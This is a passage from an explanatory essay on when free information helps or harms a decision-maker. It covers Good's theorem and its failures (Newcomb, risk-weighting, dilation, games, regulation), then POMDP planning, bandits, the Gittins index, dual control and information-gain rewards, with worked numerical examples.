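In words, if the agent supposes that it will end up with the probabilities *p\**, then its probability for any proposition *q* on that supposition is the one *p\** assigns. Its present probability for *q* therefore equals the average of the probabilities it might end up with, so Ramsey's argument about the upward-bending curve applies. Skyrms also points out that an agent who violates condition M may accept a series of bets, some now and some later, that together guarantee a loss.

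Ulysses violates the reflection principle before he meets the sirens. He believes that their song will make him stop thinking the rocks are dangerous. Even supposing that he will later give the danger a probability below 0.1, he now gives it a probability above 0.1. He does not regard hearing the song as learning, so he arranges not to hear it, and to be unable to act if he does.

Even an agent that satisfies condition M has to choose eventually, and it never would if more free information were always available and it always waited for it. Skyrms describes a demon who predicts which of two boxes a person will take and puts money under the other, $1,000 if that is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. Someone who leans towards B realizes that the money is probably under A, leans towards A, and then has the same doubt about A. If she thinks both predictions equally likely at first, she can expect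 $550 from taking B at once, but she gets nothing if she wavers forever. Good's theorem does not imply that she should keep deliberating, because it compares choosing now with choosing later, and she may never choose.

### Reports that overlap

Good also assumed that the possible observations form a partition, meaning that exactly one occurs in each state and the agent can tell which. A game with three cups shows what can happen when this assumption fails. A coin is equally likely to be under the left, middle or right cup. One helper looks under the left cup and another under the right, and each speaks only if the cup they checked is empty. The player may bet that the coin is under the middle cup, winning 3 if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong. Without help, the bet has an expected payoff of −1/3, so she declines it.

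Now suppose that she believes what the helpers say but draws no conclusion from silence. If the coin is under the left cup, she hears only that the right cup is empty, and vice versa. Either way, she gives the middle cup a probability of 1/2. If the coin is under the middle cup, she hears both helpers and becomes certain. The bet looks favourable in every case, so she always takes it and loses 1/3 on average. A player who noticed the silences would bet only after hearing both helpers, and would gain 1 on average.

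The economist John Geanakoplos studied agents with overlapping information of this kind in 1989. Condition M fails for the careless player. She starts with a probability of 1/3 for the middle cup, but her final probability will be 1/2 in two cases out of three and 1 in the other, which averages 2/3.

Defenders of Good's theorem can reply that she updated badly. She heard one helper and not the other, which together show that the coin is not in the middle. This is a good reply for the cups, but it may not cover every case. Someone who glances at an unmarked dial may rule out distant positions of the pointer without knowing exactly which ones they have ruled out. Neth cites several philosophers, including Salow and Ahmed, Dorst, and Das, who question whether learning always takes the form of a partition. If it does not, even an observer who makes no avoidable mistake may have reason to look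 away.

### A peek into Newcomb's box

Some agents are certain to process evidence correctly but rank actions by a different rule than Good's. Evidential decision theory weights an action's outcomes by their probabilities given that the agent takes that action. An action can therefore look better because it is a sign of something good, even if the action doesn't cause that good thing.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose her predictions are right 90% of the time. On the evidential theory, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of $101,000.

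Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside the opaque box, and stipulates that the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. Someone who has looked gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, whether or not the million is there. An evidential agent knows that she would then take both, and that people who take both usually find the opaque box empty. She therefore assigns an expected value of $101,000 to looking and $900,000 to refusing, and would pay up to $799,000 to avoid seeing what is in the box.

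Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so a causal agent takes both with or without the peek. The peek is worth nothing to her, but she has no reason to refuse it. Skyrms proves that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory if the observation is free and only gives information about the state of the world. Neth notes that Patrick Maher found failures of the theorem in causal decision theory too, when actions and states are not independent.

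An evidential theorist can defend refusing to peek, because most people who refuse and take one box leave with $1 million, while most who take both leave with $1,000. Evidential and causal theorists already disagree about whether that correlation is a reason to act, so the peek does not settle their dispute. It does add an awkward consequence for the evidential side, because an agent who follows that theory would pay a great deal not to learn a fact that her choice can no longer affect.

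### Agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets an agent care about the worst outcomes more than their probabilities alone would justify. If the utilities of the possible outcomes run from u₁, the worst, up to uₙ, the best, then:

REU = u₁ + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ r(P(utility of at least uᵢ)) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

The function *r* describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements over the worst outcome count for less.

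In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) use 100-ticket lotteries to show how such an agent can reject free evidence. The safe lottery pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky lottery pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. With r(p) = p² and utility measured in money, the safe lottery is worth 1,000 to the agent and the risky one is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or 990.1, so she chooses the safe one.

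Before choosing, she can find out for free whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky lottery has a 10/11 chance of paying $2,000, which is worth about 1,653 to her, and she switches to it. If it is not, both lotteries pay $1,000. Finding out therefore gives her the same payoffs as choosing the risky lottery from the start. She values this at 990.1, so the free information is worth −9.9 to her. An agent who maximizes expected utility would choose the risky lottery anyway, valuing it at 1,090, so finding out would not make that agent worse off.

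Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that, if agents choose afresh at each stage, this problem affects every theory that allows violations of the sure-thing principle. According to that principle, outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Here the two lotteries share their outcomes on tickets 12 to 100, but the agent prefers the safe lottery because those outcomes make it completely safe.

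Buchak explains this by pointing out that evidence can mislead. One time in a hundred, the agent learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, switches, and gets nothing because she holds ticket 1. For agents who maximize expected utility, the benefits of relevant evidence always outweigh this danger, but for an agent who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, they may not. Buchak also suggested that refusing evidence might be reasonable as a means to the agent's goals and still be a failure in her pursuit of truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow reject this defence. They argue that if agents may give bad outcomes extra weight when they pursue money, they may also do so when they pursue accurate beliefs, and can then have reason to avoid evidence for the sake of accuracy itself.

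The agent could avoid the problem by choosing the safe lottery in advance and sticking to it whatever she learned. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that this "resolute" approach removes the harm, but call its success somewhat trivial. The approach requires her to turn down a lottery she now values at 1,653 in favour of $1,000, merely because she once planned to. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak still defends risk-weighted agents as rational against critics who hold that only expected utility maximizers are.

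### Probabilities that become less precise

Some people cannot put a single number on a probability. Wheeler gives himself as an example. He would pay up to €10 for a ticket worth €100 if Germany wins the next football World Cup, and would not sell one for less than €90. His probabilities for a German win therefore range from 0.1 to 0.9.

Someone now tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with the tournament. Consider the proposition that the coin lands heads if and only if Germany wins. Its probability is exactly 1/2, whatever the chance of a German win, because the coin is equally likely to match the result or not. But once the coin has landed heads, the proposition is true only if Germany wins, so its probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. This widening, which statisticians call dilation, also happens if the coin lands tails, because the proposition is then true only if Germany loses.

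Free information can make an agent worse off if she ranks options by their lowest expected payoff over a range of probabilities. Suppose she gives a proposition a probability of exactly 0.5 before a coin toss, but a range of 0.1 to 0.9 after seeing the coin, whichever way it lands. She must either bet on the proposition, winning €1 if it is true and losing €1 if it is false, or pay €0.50 to avoid the bet. Before the toss, the bet has an expected payoff of 0, so she takes it. After she sees the coin, the bet's lowest expected payoff is 0.1 − 0.9 = −€0.80, so she pays the €0.50. She can foresee this before the toss, so she would prefer not to see the coin.

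After heads she acts as if a German win had probability 0.1, and after tails as if it had probability 0.9, so no single probability in her range supports this behaviour. An agent who used either number throughout would keep the bet after at least one of the two results, and by Good's theorem the free information would not lower her expected utility. The harm therefore comes from combining a range of probabilities with a rule that recalculates the worst case after each observation. A rule that allowed any action that is best for some probability in the range would let her keep the bet after either result.

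Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld observed in 2008 that, of the theories they knew, only expected utility theory with a single probability distribution of the standard kind never recommends paying to avoid free data. Many philosophers and economists treat this as an argument for that theory. Neth objects that even expected utility maximizers should sometimes refuse free information, if they doubt that they will update correctly. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because Neth's agent refuses for fear of making a mistake, while the risk-weighted agent and the agent with a range of probabilities refuse even when they are certain to make none.

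### When other people are involved

Good noted in 1974 that his theorem applies to an agent's own learning and fails when one person decides whether another should learn something. Suppose the student thinks a car has a 0.5 chance of a failing gearbox, while her father thinks the chance is 0.7. Neither would buy it without a test drive. By her probabilities, taking the drive has an expected utility of 200, because she would buy the car if the drive went smoothly. By his probabilities, her plan has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 0.25 × 2,000 = −80. So he may hope she does not take the drive, even if he wants only what is best for her.

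In games, where each person's result depends on what others do, an agent can be worse off because others know it is informed. Wheeler takes an example from Martin Osborne's textbook *An Introduction to Game Theory*. Ann chooses Top or Bottom, and Ben simultaneously chooses Left, Middle or Right. There are two equally likely states. The example leaves some numbers open, and with one choice of them, the payoffs in state 1 are as follows, with Ann's first:

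| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

In state 2, the payoffs for Middle and Right swap. If neither player knows the state, Ben does best with Left. It gives him 1 if Ann plays Top and 2 if she plays Bottom, while Middle and Right each give him an average of 0.75 and 1.5. Ann expects him to play Left, so she plays Bottom, and each of them gets 2.

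Suppose that Ben learns the state, and Ann knows that he has. He will play Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, because these are his best choices whatever Ann does. Ann therefore plays Top. Ben's payoff falls by 0.5, to 1.5, and Ann's falls to 1. Ben would like to promise to ignore what he has learned and play Left, but Ann has no reason to believe him. If he could learn the state secretly, Ann would still play Bottom and his payoff would rise by 1, to 3.

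George Akerlof's 1970 study of the used-car market describes a similar problem. In an example with invented numbers, half of the cars are sound, worth $8,000 to their sellers and $10,000 to buyers, and half are failing, worth $2,000 to sellers and $3,000 to buyers. If nobody can tell which are which, every car can sell for between $5,000 and $6,500, which benefits both sides. If only the sellers can tell, no owner of a sound car will accept $6,500, so buyers infer that any car offered at that price is failing. They will then pay no more than $3,000, and the sound cars go unsold. Dealers have responded by certifying cars and offering warranties, which gives buyers some of the dealers' knowledge. Wheeler points out that the market would also recover if dealers knew as little as their customers.

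Information can do harm even when everyone receives it. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that news of a loss can arrive before people have had a chance to insure against it. Suppose a flood will destroy the harvest of one of two farmers, each equally at risk. Each harvest is worth 100, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what he has. If they agree to share the surviving harvest, each gets 50, for a utility of about 7.1. If a free public forecast reveals whose field will flood before they agree, the other farmer has no reason to share, and each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is 5.

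Osborne wrote that harm of this kind arises only in games, because a lone decision-maker can ignore what it learns. Wheeler disagrees and cites the World Cup bet, which involves only one agent. Such cases do exist, but Osborne's claim still holds for the agents in Good's theorem, who assign a single probability to each event and maximize expected utility.

### When a rule decides

A regulation can also take away an agent's freedom to ignore what it learns. Suppose that the owner of a bridge thinks a repair costs half as much as a failure, while the public counts the cost of a repair as only 0.35 of a failure. The regulator therefore requires a repair whenever the probability of failure reaches 35%. The owner would rather wait until it reached 50%. A weak test, whose result the owner has to report, will move the probability up or down by four percentage points, with equal chances. If a failure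 costs 1 and a repair removes all risk of it, the test has these values:

| Probability of failure before the test | Owner without the rule | Owner under the rule | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0 | −0.06 | 0.015 |
| 36% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.015 |

At 34%, the owner would pay to avoid the test, fearing that it will force an unwanted repair. At 36%, the rule already requires a repair, and the test offers an even chance of avoiding it. Without the rule, the test would be worth nothing at either point, because no result would lead the owner to repair the bridge.

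Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, study the same two effects in structures that need maintenance over many years. Epistemic constraints are rules that depend on what an agent believes, such as a limit on the probability of failure. In their main example, a component can be intact, damaged or failed, and a damaged one deteriorates three times as fast as an intact one. A repair costs the owner half as much as a failure, but it costs society only a quarter as much as a failure. The best policy for society is to repair when the probability of damage exceeds 35%, but the owner would prefer to wait until about 60%.

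When the component's damage probability is just below the 35% threshold, a single free but noisy inspection costs the owner about 8% of the cost of a failure, if no further inspections will follow. Just above the threshold, the same inspection is worth far more to the owner than it would be without the rule. Because the probability usually stays below the threshold, the harm outweighs the benefit over time, and permanent access to the inspections costs the owner an average of 16% of the cost of a failure. More precise inspections are usually worth more, but near the threshold even an almost uninformative one can help or harm the owner considerably.

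The value of information is never negative for society here, because the policy is the best one by society's own measure of costs. But the owner decides whether to install the sensors, so Li and Pozzi also examine a flexible rule that lets an owner who collects more information wait longer before repairing. The best threshold for society rises from 35% to 44% with a noisy sensor and to 52% with a more precise one. Both higher thresholds are closer to what the owner would choose, so the owner has less reason to avoid the information.

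## How is learning weighed against acting toward the goal?

Most of the calculations so far covered one observation followed by one choice, but a delivery robot in an office building faces a series of choices. At every junction it can stop to read the signs or keep driving down a corridor that may be the wrong one, and either choice changes what it knows at the next junction. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) describes this as a choice between putting effort into sensing and trying to reach the goal without the information.

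The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It comes from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra explained it to artificial intelligence researchers in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998).

### Planning over belief states

A POMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations and three tables of numbers. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent then observes *o*. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which takes the place of utility. The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief state *b*, and after each action and observation it computes a new one:

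b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) / P(o | a, b)

This is Bayes' rule with one extra step. The sum first adjusts the probabilities for how the action may have changed the world, and the observation then revises them.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look the same. A move east succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise takes the agent west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent initially believes it is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for those squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent was only trying to reach the goal, but it has learned that it is probably in square 4, past the goal, and should turn back.

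The belief state contains everything in the agent's history that is useful for predicting what comes next. The agent can therefore plan as if the belief state were the state of the world, and the value of a belief state is:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × Σₒ P(o | a, b) × V(b′) ]

The first term in the brackets is the action's average immediate reward. The second is the average value of the belief states the action may lead to. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. V appears on both sides of the equation, so a planner with a fixed number of steps starts from the last step, where only the first term matters, and works backwards.

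The equation has no separate reward for information. Reading a sign lowers the first term, because it takes time, and can raise the second, because V tends to be higher where the agent knows what to do. Driving on also changes both terms. Kaelbling and colleagues draw no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gain information, because in general every action does both. For example, stopping to ask a question also delays the robot, and a robot that crashes into a dead end also learns that the corridor is blocked. The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents makes the same point with its example of checking for smoke, which the agent can treat like any other action.

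Kaelbling and colleagues argue that such an agent cannot earn reward merely by believing that it is in a good state, because its beliefs come from a correct model of the world and therefore match the true probabilities. This argument depends on the model being correct. An agent with a wrong model can overvalue both looking and acting.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues imagine an agent facing two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, with equal chances. The agent gains 10 for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses it 1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. In the original problem, a new round starts after every opening and the agent can never leave. The figures below are for a single round with no discount, in which the agent can also walk away for 0.

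Opening a door at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Listening once and then opening the door that seems safer has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 − 1 = −7.5. Both are worse than walking away, which is worth 0. Opening a door is better than leaving only if the probability of choosing correctly is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and listening once raises it only to 0.85.

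A report of the tiger on the left cancels one on the right, so the agent only needs to track the lead, which is how many more reports place the tiger on one side than on the other. The next table shows what happens if the agent listens until the lead reaches a chosen number and then opens the safer door.

| Lead before opening | Probability of the right door | Average number of listens | Expected payoff from opening | Value after listening costs |
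|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 1 | −6.50 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 6.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.24 | 9.40 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.70 | 9.89 | 4.19 |

Waiting for a lead of 3 is best. Compared with a lead of 2, it takes about 1.6 more listens on average and adds 2.7 to the expected payoff. Going on to a lead of 4 takes about 1.5 more listens and adds only 0.5. (The next section takes up the general question of when to stop.)

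An agent with a limited number of listens does worse, and sometimes has to walk away. Working backwards through the value equation gives the best it can expect:

| Listens allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected value | 0 | 0 | 2.98 | 3.06 | 4.32 | 4.36 |

With two listens, the agent opens a door if the reports agree and leaves if they do not. The reports are both right with probability 0.7225 and both wrong with probability 0.0225, so the plan is worth 7.225 − 2.25 − 2 = 2.975. A third listen adds little, because the agent can use it only to check two reports that already agree. A fourth adds much more, because an agent whose first two reports disagree still has two listens left to try the same plan again.

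### Why one-step lookahead refuses to listen

An agent that uses one-step lookahead values listening as if it had to choose immediately afterwards. At the start of the tiger problem, one report gives a probability of only 0.85, which is too low to justify opening a door. The agent would walk away after either report, so it values listening at 0 before costs and −1 after them. It therefore walks away at once and gets nothing, although the best plan starts with listening and is worth 5.16.

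The first listen is valuable because it makes the second one valuable. If a second report agrees with the first, the probability rises to 0.97 and the agent should open the door. After one report, an agent would expect 3.975 from listening again, and even one-step lookahead would recommend it. But an agent that relies on one-step lookahead never listens the first time.

Removing the option to walk away only delays the agent's mistake. The agent now listens once, because opening a door after listening is worth −7.5 instead of −45. It doesn't listen a second time, because another report would either confirm its choice of door or leave it with no preference, so no single report can improve the choice. It then opens a door with a 15% chance of meeting the tiger.

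Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, found the same difficulty in programs that question people about their preferences before recommending something. Each question takes the user some effort. Earlier work by Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr had the program ask the single question with the highest value of information. Boutilier points out that such a program does nothing to reduce its uncertainty if no single question can change the recommendation. Boutilier instead puts questions and final recommendations into one value equation, so that the value of a question includes the value of later questions.

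Looking slightly further ahead is sometimes enough. An agent that considered two reports at a time would listen until it had a lead of 3, and so would get the full 5.16. But the necessary depth varies by problem, and the number of possible sequences of reports grows quickly with depth. A later section discusses this growth.

The best rule also depends on what the agent could be doing instead of listening. For the original repeating problem with discounted rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should open a door at a lead of 2. Each listen reduces the agent's reward by 1 and delays the next round. Even without a discount, opening at a lead of 2 earns an average of 3.99 every 3.68 steps, or 1.08 per step, while waiting for a lead of 3 earns only 0.98 per step. If listening is right only 65% of the time, they found that the agent needs a lead of 5. In the single-round version,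 an agent with the same accuracy should walk away at once, because the expected benefit of listening would never make up for the reward lost by doing it.

### Actions that earn and inform at once

Listening at the door brings no reward by itself. But in many problems the agent learns about an option only by using it, as a doctor does with a new drug or a diner with a new restaurant. The standard model of such problems is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The agent pulls one arm at a time, receives a reward and learns something about that arm only.

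Suppose one machine is known to pay 1 on 60% of pulls. A second machine is new, and the agent considers every payout rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the chance of a payout on its first pull is 1/2. By Bayes' rule, after *s* payouts and *f* misses, the chance of a payout on the next pull is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This chance rises to 2/3 if the first pull pays and falls to 1/3 if it misses.

With one pull left, the agent should use the known machine. With two pulls left, trying the new machine first gives an expected payout of 1/2 on the first pull. If it pays, which happens half the time, the agent stays with it for an expected 2/3 on the second pull. Otherwise, the agent goes back to the known machine for an expected 0.6. The expected total is 1.13, below the 1.20 from using the known machine twice. The table continues this calculation, and its last column gives the payout rate at which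 a known machine would be as good a first choice as the new one.

| Pulls left | Known machine only | New machine first, then the best choice | Break-even rate for a known machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.09 | 0.64 |

Trying the new machine always brings an expected loss of 0.1 on the first pull. The agent can then keep using it if it turns out to be good, or stop if it seems bad. The possible gain therefore grows with the number of pulls left, while the initial loss stays the same. With four pulls left, the new machine becomes the better choice. As the number of pulls grows without limit, the break-even rate approaches 1, because even a small chance of finding a better machine eventually makes up for that loss. Similarly, a newcomer to a city has more reason to try an unfamiliar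 restaurant than someone who is leaving tomorrow.

### The Gittins index

The calculation becomes much harder when several arms are uncertain. If each of ten arms could be in any of 100 states of knowledge, a planner would have to consider 100¹⁰ combinations. In 1974 John Gittins and David Jones published a way to avoid this, which *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) calls a landmark. They showed that the agent can calculate a number for each arm separately, now called its Gittins index, and pull the arm with the highest index. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes this as reducing one *n*-dimensional problem to *n* one-dimensional problems.

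The index is a sure payment per pull that would be exactly as attractive as the arm, if the agent could switch to that payment at any time and keep it from then on. Formally, it is:

Index = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of pulls before stopping)

The break-even rates in the table come from the same ratio with a fixed number of pulls instead of a discount.

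Suppose one trial is enough to reveal whether an arm pays. Arm C has an equal chance of paying 6 on every pull or never paying. Arm D has a 0.2 probability of paying 10 on every pull, and otherwise never pays. For an arm with probability *p* of paying *M* on every pull, a sure payment λ is equally attractive when λ = pM + (1 − p)γλ. The right side is the value of trying the arm, then staying with it if it pays or taking the sure payment if it doesn't. Solving for λ gives pM / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

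| Discount factor | Index of arm C | Index of arm D | Arm to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | C |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.33 | C |
| 0.9 | 5.45 | 7.14 | D |

An agent that cares only about the next pull chooses C, because its average is 3 and D's is 2. A more patient agent chooses D, because a success would give it 10 on every later pull. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should leave C even after C yields 6, because D's index of 7.14 is higher.

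The same idea applies to search. In the economist Martin Weitzman's Pandora's box problem, the agent can pay to open any number of boxes but keep the contents of only one. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) give an example where the agent already has an open box worth 10. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. Opening either box costs 1.

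Opening box 1 and then stopping would improve the agent's result by ½ × (14 − 10) − 1 = 1 on average, while opening only box 2 would improve it by ⅕ × (18 − 10) − 1 = 0.6. One-step lookahead therefore starts with box 1 and goes on to box 2 if box 1 is empty, which gives an average result of 11.3. Starting with box 2 and going on to box 1 if box 2 is empty gives 11.4. The agent opens a second box more often in this order, which lowers its result by 0.3 on average. But one time in ten both boxes are full, and the agent then leaves with 18 instead of 14, which raises its result by 0.4 on average.

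The Gittins index gives the right order. A box's index, which economists call its reservation price, is the value α that the agent would already need to hold for the expected improvement from opening the box to equal the cost of opening it. Box 1's index solves ½ × (14 − α) = 1, which gives 12, and box 2's solves ⅕ × (18 − α) = 1, which gives 13. The agent therefore opens box 2 first, and it stops once it holds a value greater than the index of every unopened box. One-step lookahead loses only 0.1 here, but Scully and Terenin note that it can fall short by any amount in other cases.

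Gittins's rule is optimal only if the arms are independent and each arm stays unchanged while the agent uses others. For ordinary bandits, the proof also requires a constant discount factor over an unlimited future, so the rule may not be optimal when the agent has a fixed number of pulls and several uncertain arms. For Pandora's box, the rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal if the agent can take a box without opening it. Scully and Terenin argue that the index is still a good design principle when these conditions don't hold, and they report strong results in scheduling and in optimizing functions that take substantial resources to evaluate.

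### Steering a system while learning how it responds

Engineers met the same problem in designing controllers for systems whose behaviour is only partly known. The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum named it "dual control" in a series of papers that began in 1960. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) summarizes his observation that the best controllers for uncertain nonlinear systems tend both to regulate and to experiment. Ordinary adaptive control revises its estimates from past observations. Dual control also accounts for future observations, as *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains, so it can choose an input partly for what the response will reveal.

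Uncertainty has two opposite effects on such a controller. One, which engineers call caution, is that it acts less strongly. Suppose a heater warms a tank by *b* degrees for each unit of power, and the controller assigns equal probability to *b* being 1 or 3. It needs to raise the temperature by 6 degrees, and its loss is the square of the remaining error. If it treated *b* as exactly 2, it would use 3 units of power and have an expected loss of 9. Using 2.4 units reduces the expected loss to 7.2, because the tank overheats less if *b* is 3.

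The other effect is probing. Suppose the tank is now at the right temperature, but cold water will lower it by 6 degrees in an hour. A controller that is only cautious does nothing until then, and its expected loss is 7.2. A dual controller can add half a unit of power now, which warms the tank by either 0.5 or 1.5 degrees, for an expected loss of 1.25. It can then work out *b* from the thermometer reading and correct for the cold water exactly. A smaller probe would disturb the tank less, but a noisy thermometer might not distinguish the two outcomes. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes that in most systems, more excitation improves estimates but worsens control.

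A cautious controller uses smaller inputs, but probing the system requires larger ones. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) describes two ways to resolve this conflict when an exact solution would take too much computation. Implicit methods approximate the full value equation, so any probing results from the calculation. Explicit methods use a separate rule to add a probing signal. This signal is simpler to design, but the designer must choose its size and what it should test.

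A numerical comparison in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) suggests that what a controller probes matters as well as how much it probes. It compared three controllers over 100 steps. One did no deliberate exploration, one added random noise to its inputs, and a dual controller aimed its probes at the parameters that mattered most for later control. The noisy controller did slightly better than the dual one after exploration ended, but its exploration had added too much cost, and the dual controller had the lowest total cost. The people who designed the dual method chose the system, and they simulated only one.

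The time remaining affects probing just as it affects the choice between slot machines. In the simulations in *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem* (2019), the controller stopped exploring partway through its mission, since it would have little time to use anything it learned later.

### Rewards for information itself

All these methods value information only for what the agent can later do with it. A designer can also reward the agent directly for becoming more certain. One reason to do this is that knowledge may be the purpose of the task. Veiga and Renoux (2023) surveyed 51 papers on such tasks, which include patrolling and tracking, in *From Reactive to Active Sensing*. They describe a robot that has to locate a person in a building and earns its reward only when the two are in the same place. After searching every room but one, the robot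 can work out where the person is, but it still has to visit the last room to earn the reward.

A reward that depends on the belief state solves this problem. Mauricio Araya-López and colleagues proposed a general model of this kind in 2010, called the ρ-POMDP. A common choice of reward is:

ρ(b) = log₂(number of states) − H(b)

Here H is the entropy of the belief state. The reward is 0 when all states are equally likely and highest when the agent is certain. Many systems combine the two kinds of reward, with weight ω on the ordinary reward and 1 − ω on ρ(b). Veiga and Renoux consider this mixture the most suitable for real applications, where a robot also has to save energy and do other work. But they found few reports of anyone using the general models in practice.

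Designers also add such rewards when knowledge is only a means to the goal, to make up for planning only a short way ahead. Eck uses them in *Reflective, Deliberative Information Gathering* to improve the long-term results of the quick, short-term planning that small sensors and robots can manage. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) notes that some approximate planners never take information-gathering actions, and that researchers have added special rules to make them do so.

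In the tiger problem, the first listen provides 0.39 bits on average. An agent that uses one-step lookahead refuses it because it sees a cost of 1 and no benefit. With a bonus of 2.6 per bit, the listen appears worth 2.6 × 0.39 − 1, or slightly more than 0, so the agent listens. It then keeps listening until it reaches a lead of 3, which is the best rule. The bonus raises its real expected payoff from 0 to 5.16.

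Suppose there is also a face-down playing card beside the doors, and looking at it reduces the agent's reward by 1. The card has nothing to do with the tiger, but it is equally likely to be any of 52 cards, so looking at it provides 5.7 bits of information. The bonus makes the look seem worth 13.8, so the agent looks at the card before it listens. If someone replaces the card with a new random one after every look, the agent will never open a door, because even the right door gives a reward of only 10. Reinforcement learning researchers call a version of this the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching static on a screen.

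The bonus fails here because the number of bits an action provides can differ from how useful they are, as with the gearbox receipt. The two differ less when the task is to identify something. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) covers programs that buy test results one at a time before classifying a case, and finds that maximizing reward in that setting goes together with reducing uncertainty about the answer. It adds that this need not hold for POMDPs in general, and that rewarding each reduction in uncertainty can make an agent more short-sighted.

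Designers usually choose the weight on information gain by trial and error. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, argue that theory can determine it. They start from active inference, a framework from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference. An agent in this framework minimizes expected free energy, which combines progress toward preferred outcomes with expected information gain. For tasks in which the agent observes and then commits to a decision, they prove that minimizing expected free energy is equivalent to solving a ρ-POMDP with an information bonus whose weight is exactly 1, with information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

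In Cooper and Velasquez's experiments, planners with the bonus did much better than planners that looked equally far ahead without it. On one grid task, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 66.5%. The bonus helped most when the agent had to choose among several ways to observe. But on five simpler tasks, a weight of 1 gave the highest reward in only two. A weight of 0.5 was best in the other three, and in one of these Cooper and Velasquez say their agent explored too much.

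The claim that theory removes the need for tuning is also open to doubt. Cooper and Velasquez use the task's rewards without rescaling them. Changing the units from dollars to cents would multiply every reward and cost by 100, which leaves the best ordinary plan the same but makes the bonus count for a hundredth as much. The designer therefore still sets the weight by choosing the units. In the single-round tiger problem with the option to leave, a one-step agent would need a weight of about 3.7 per nat to accept the cost of the first listen. A weight of 1 is too small for that but large enough to make the agent accept the cost of one look at the irrelevant card, which provides almost 4 nats.

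Some designs limit the damage. Veiga and Renoux describe an agent that can bet on the values of particular features, with stakes set by the designer so that betting is worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence. The agent then has no reason to study a card it cannot bet on. Eck uses potential-based reward shaping, in which the agent receives a bonus when its certainty rises and loses it when its certainty falls or the task ends. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the best long-run plan unchanged. The agent would lose whatever it had earned by looking at the card when the card was replaced, so it could not profit from looking repeatedly. A planner that doesn't look ahead to the end of the task still counts the bonus without the later loss, so the bonus encourages it to listen, but the card can still distract it.

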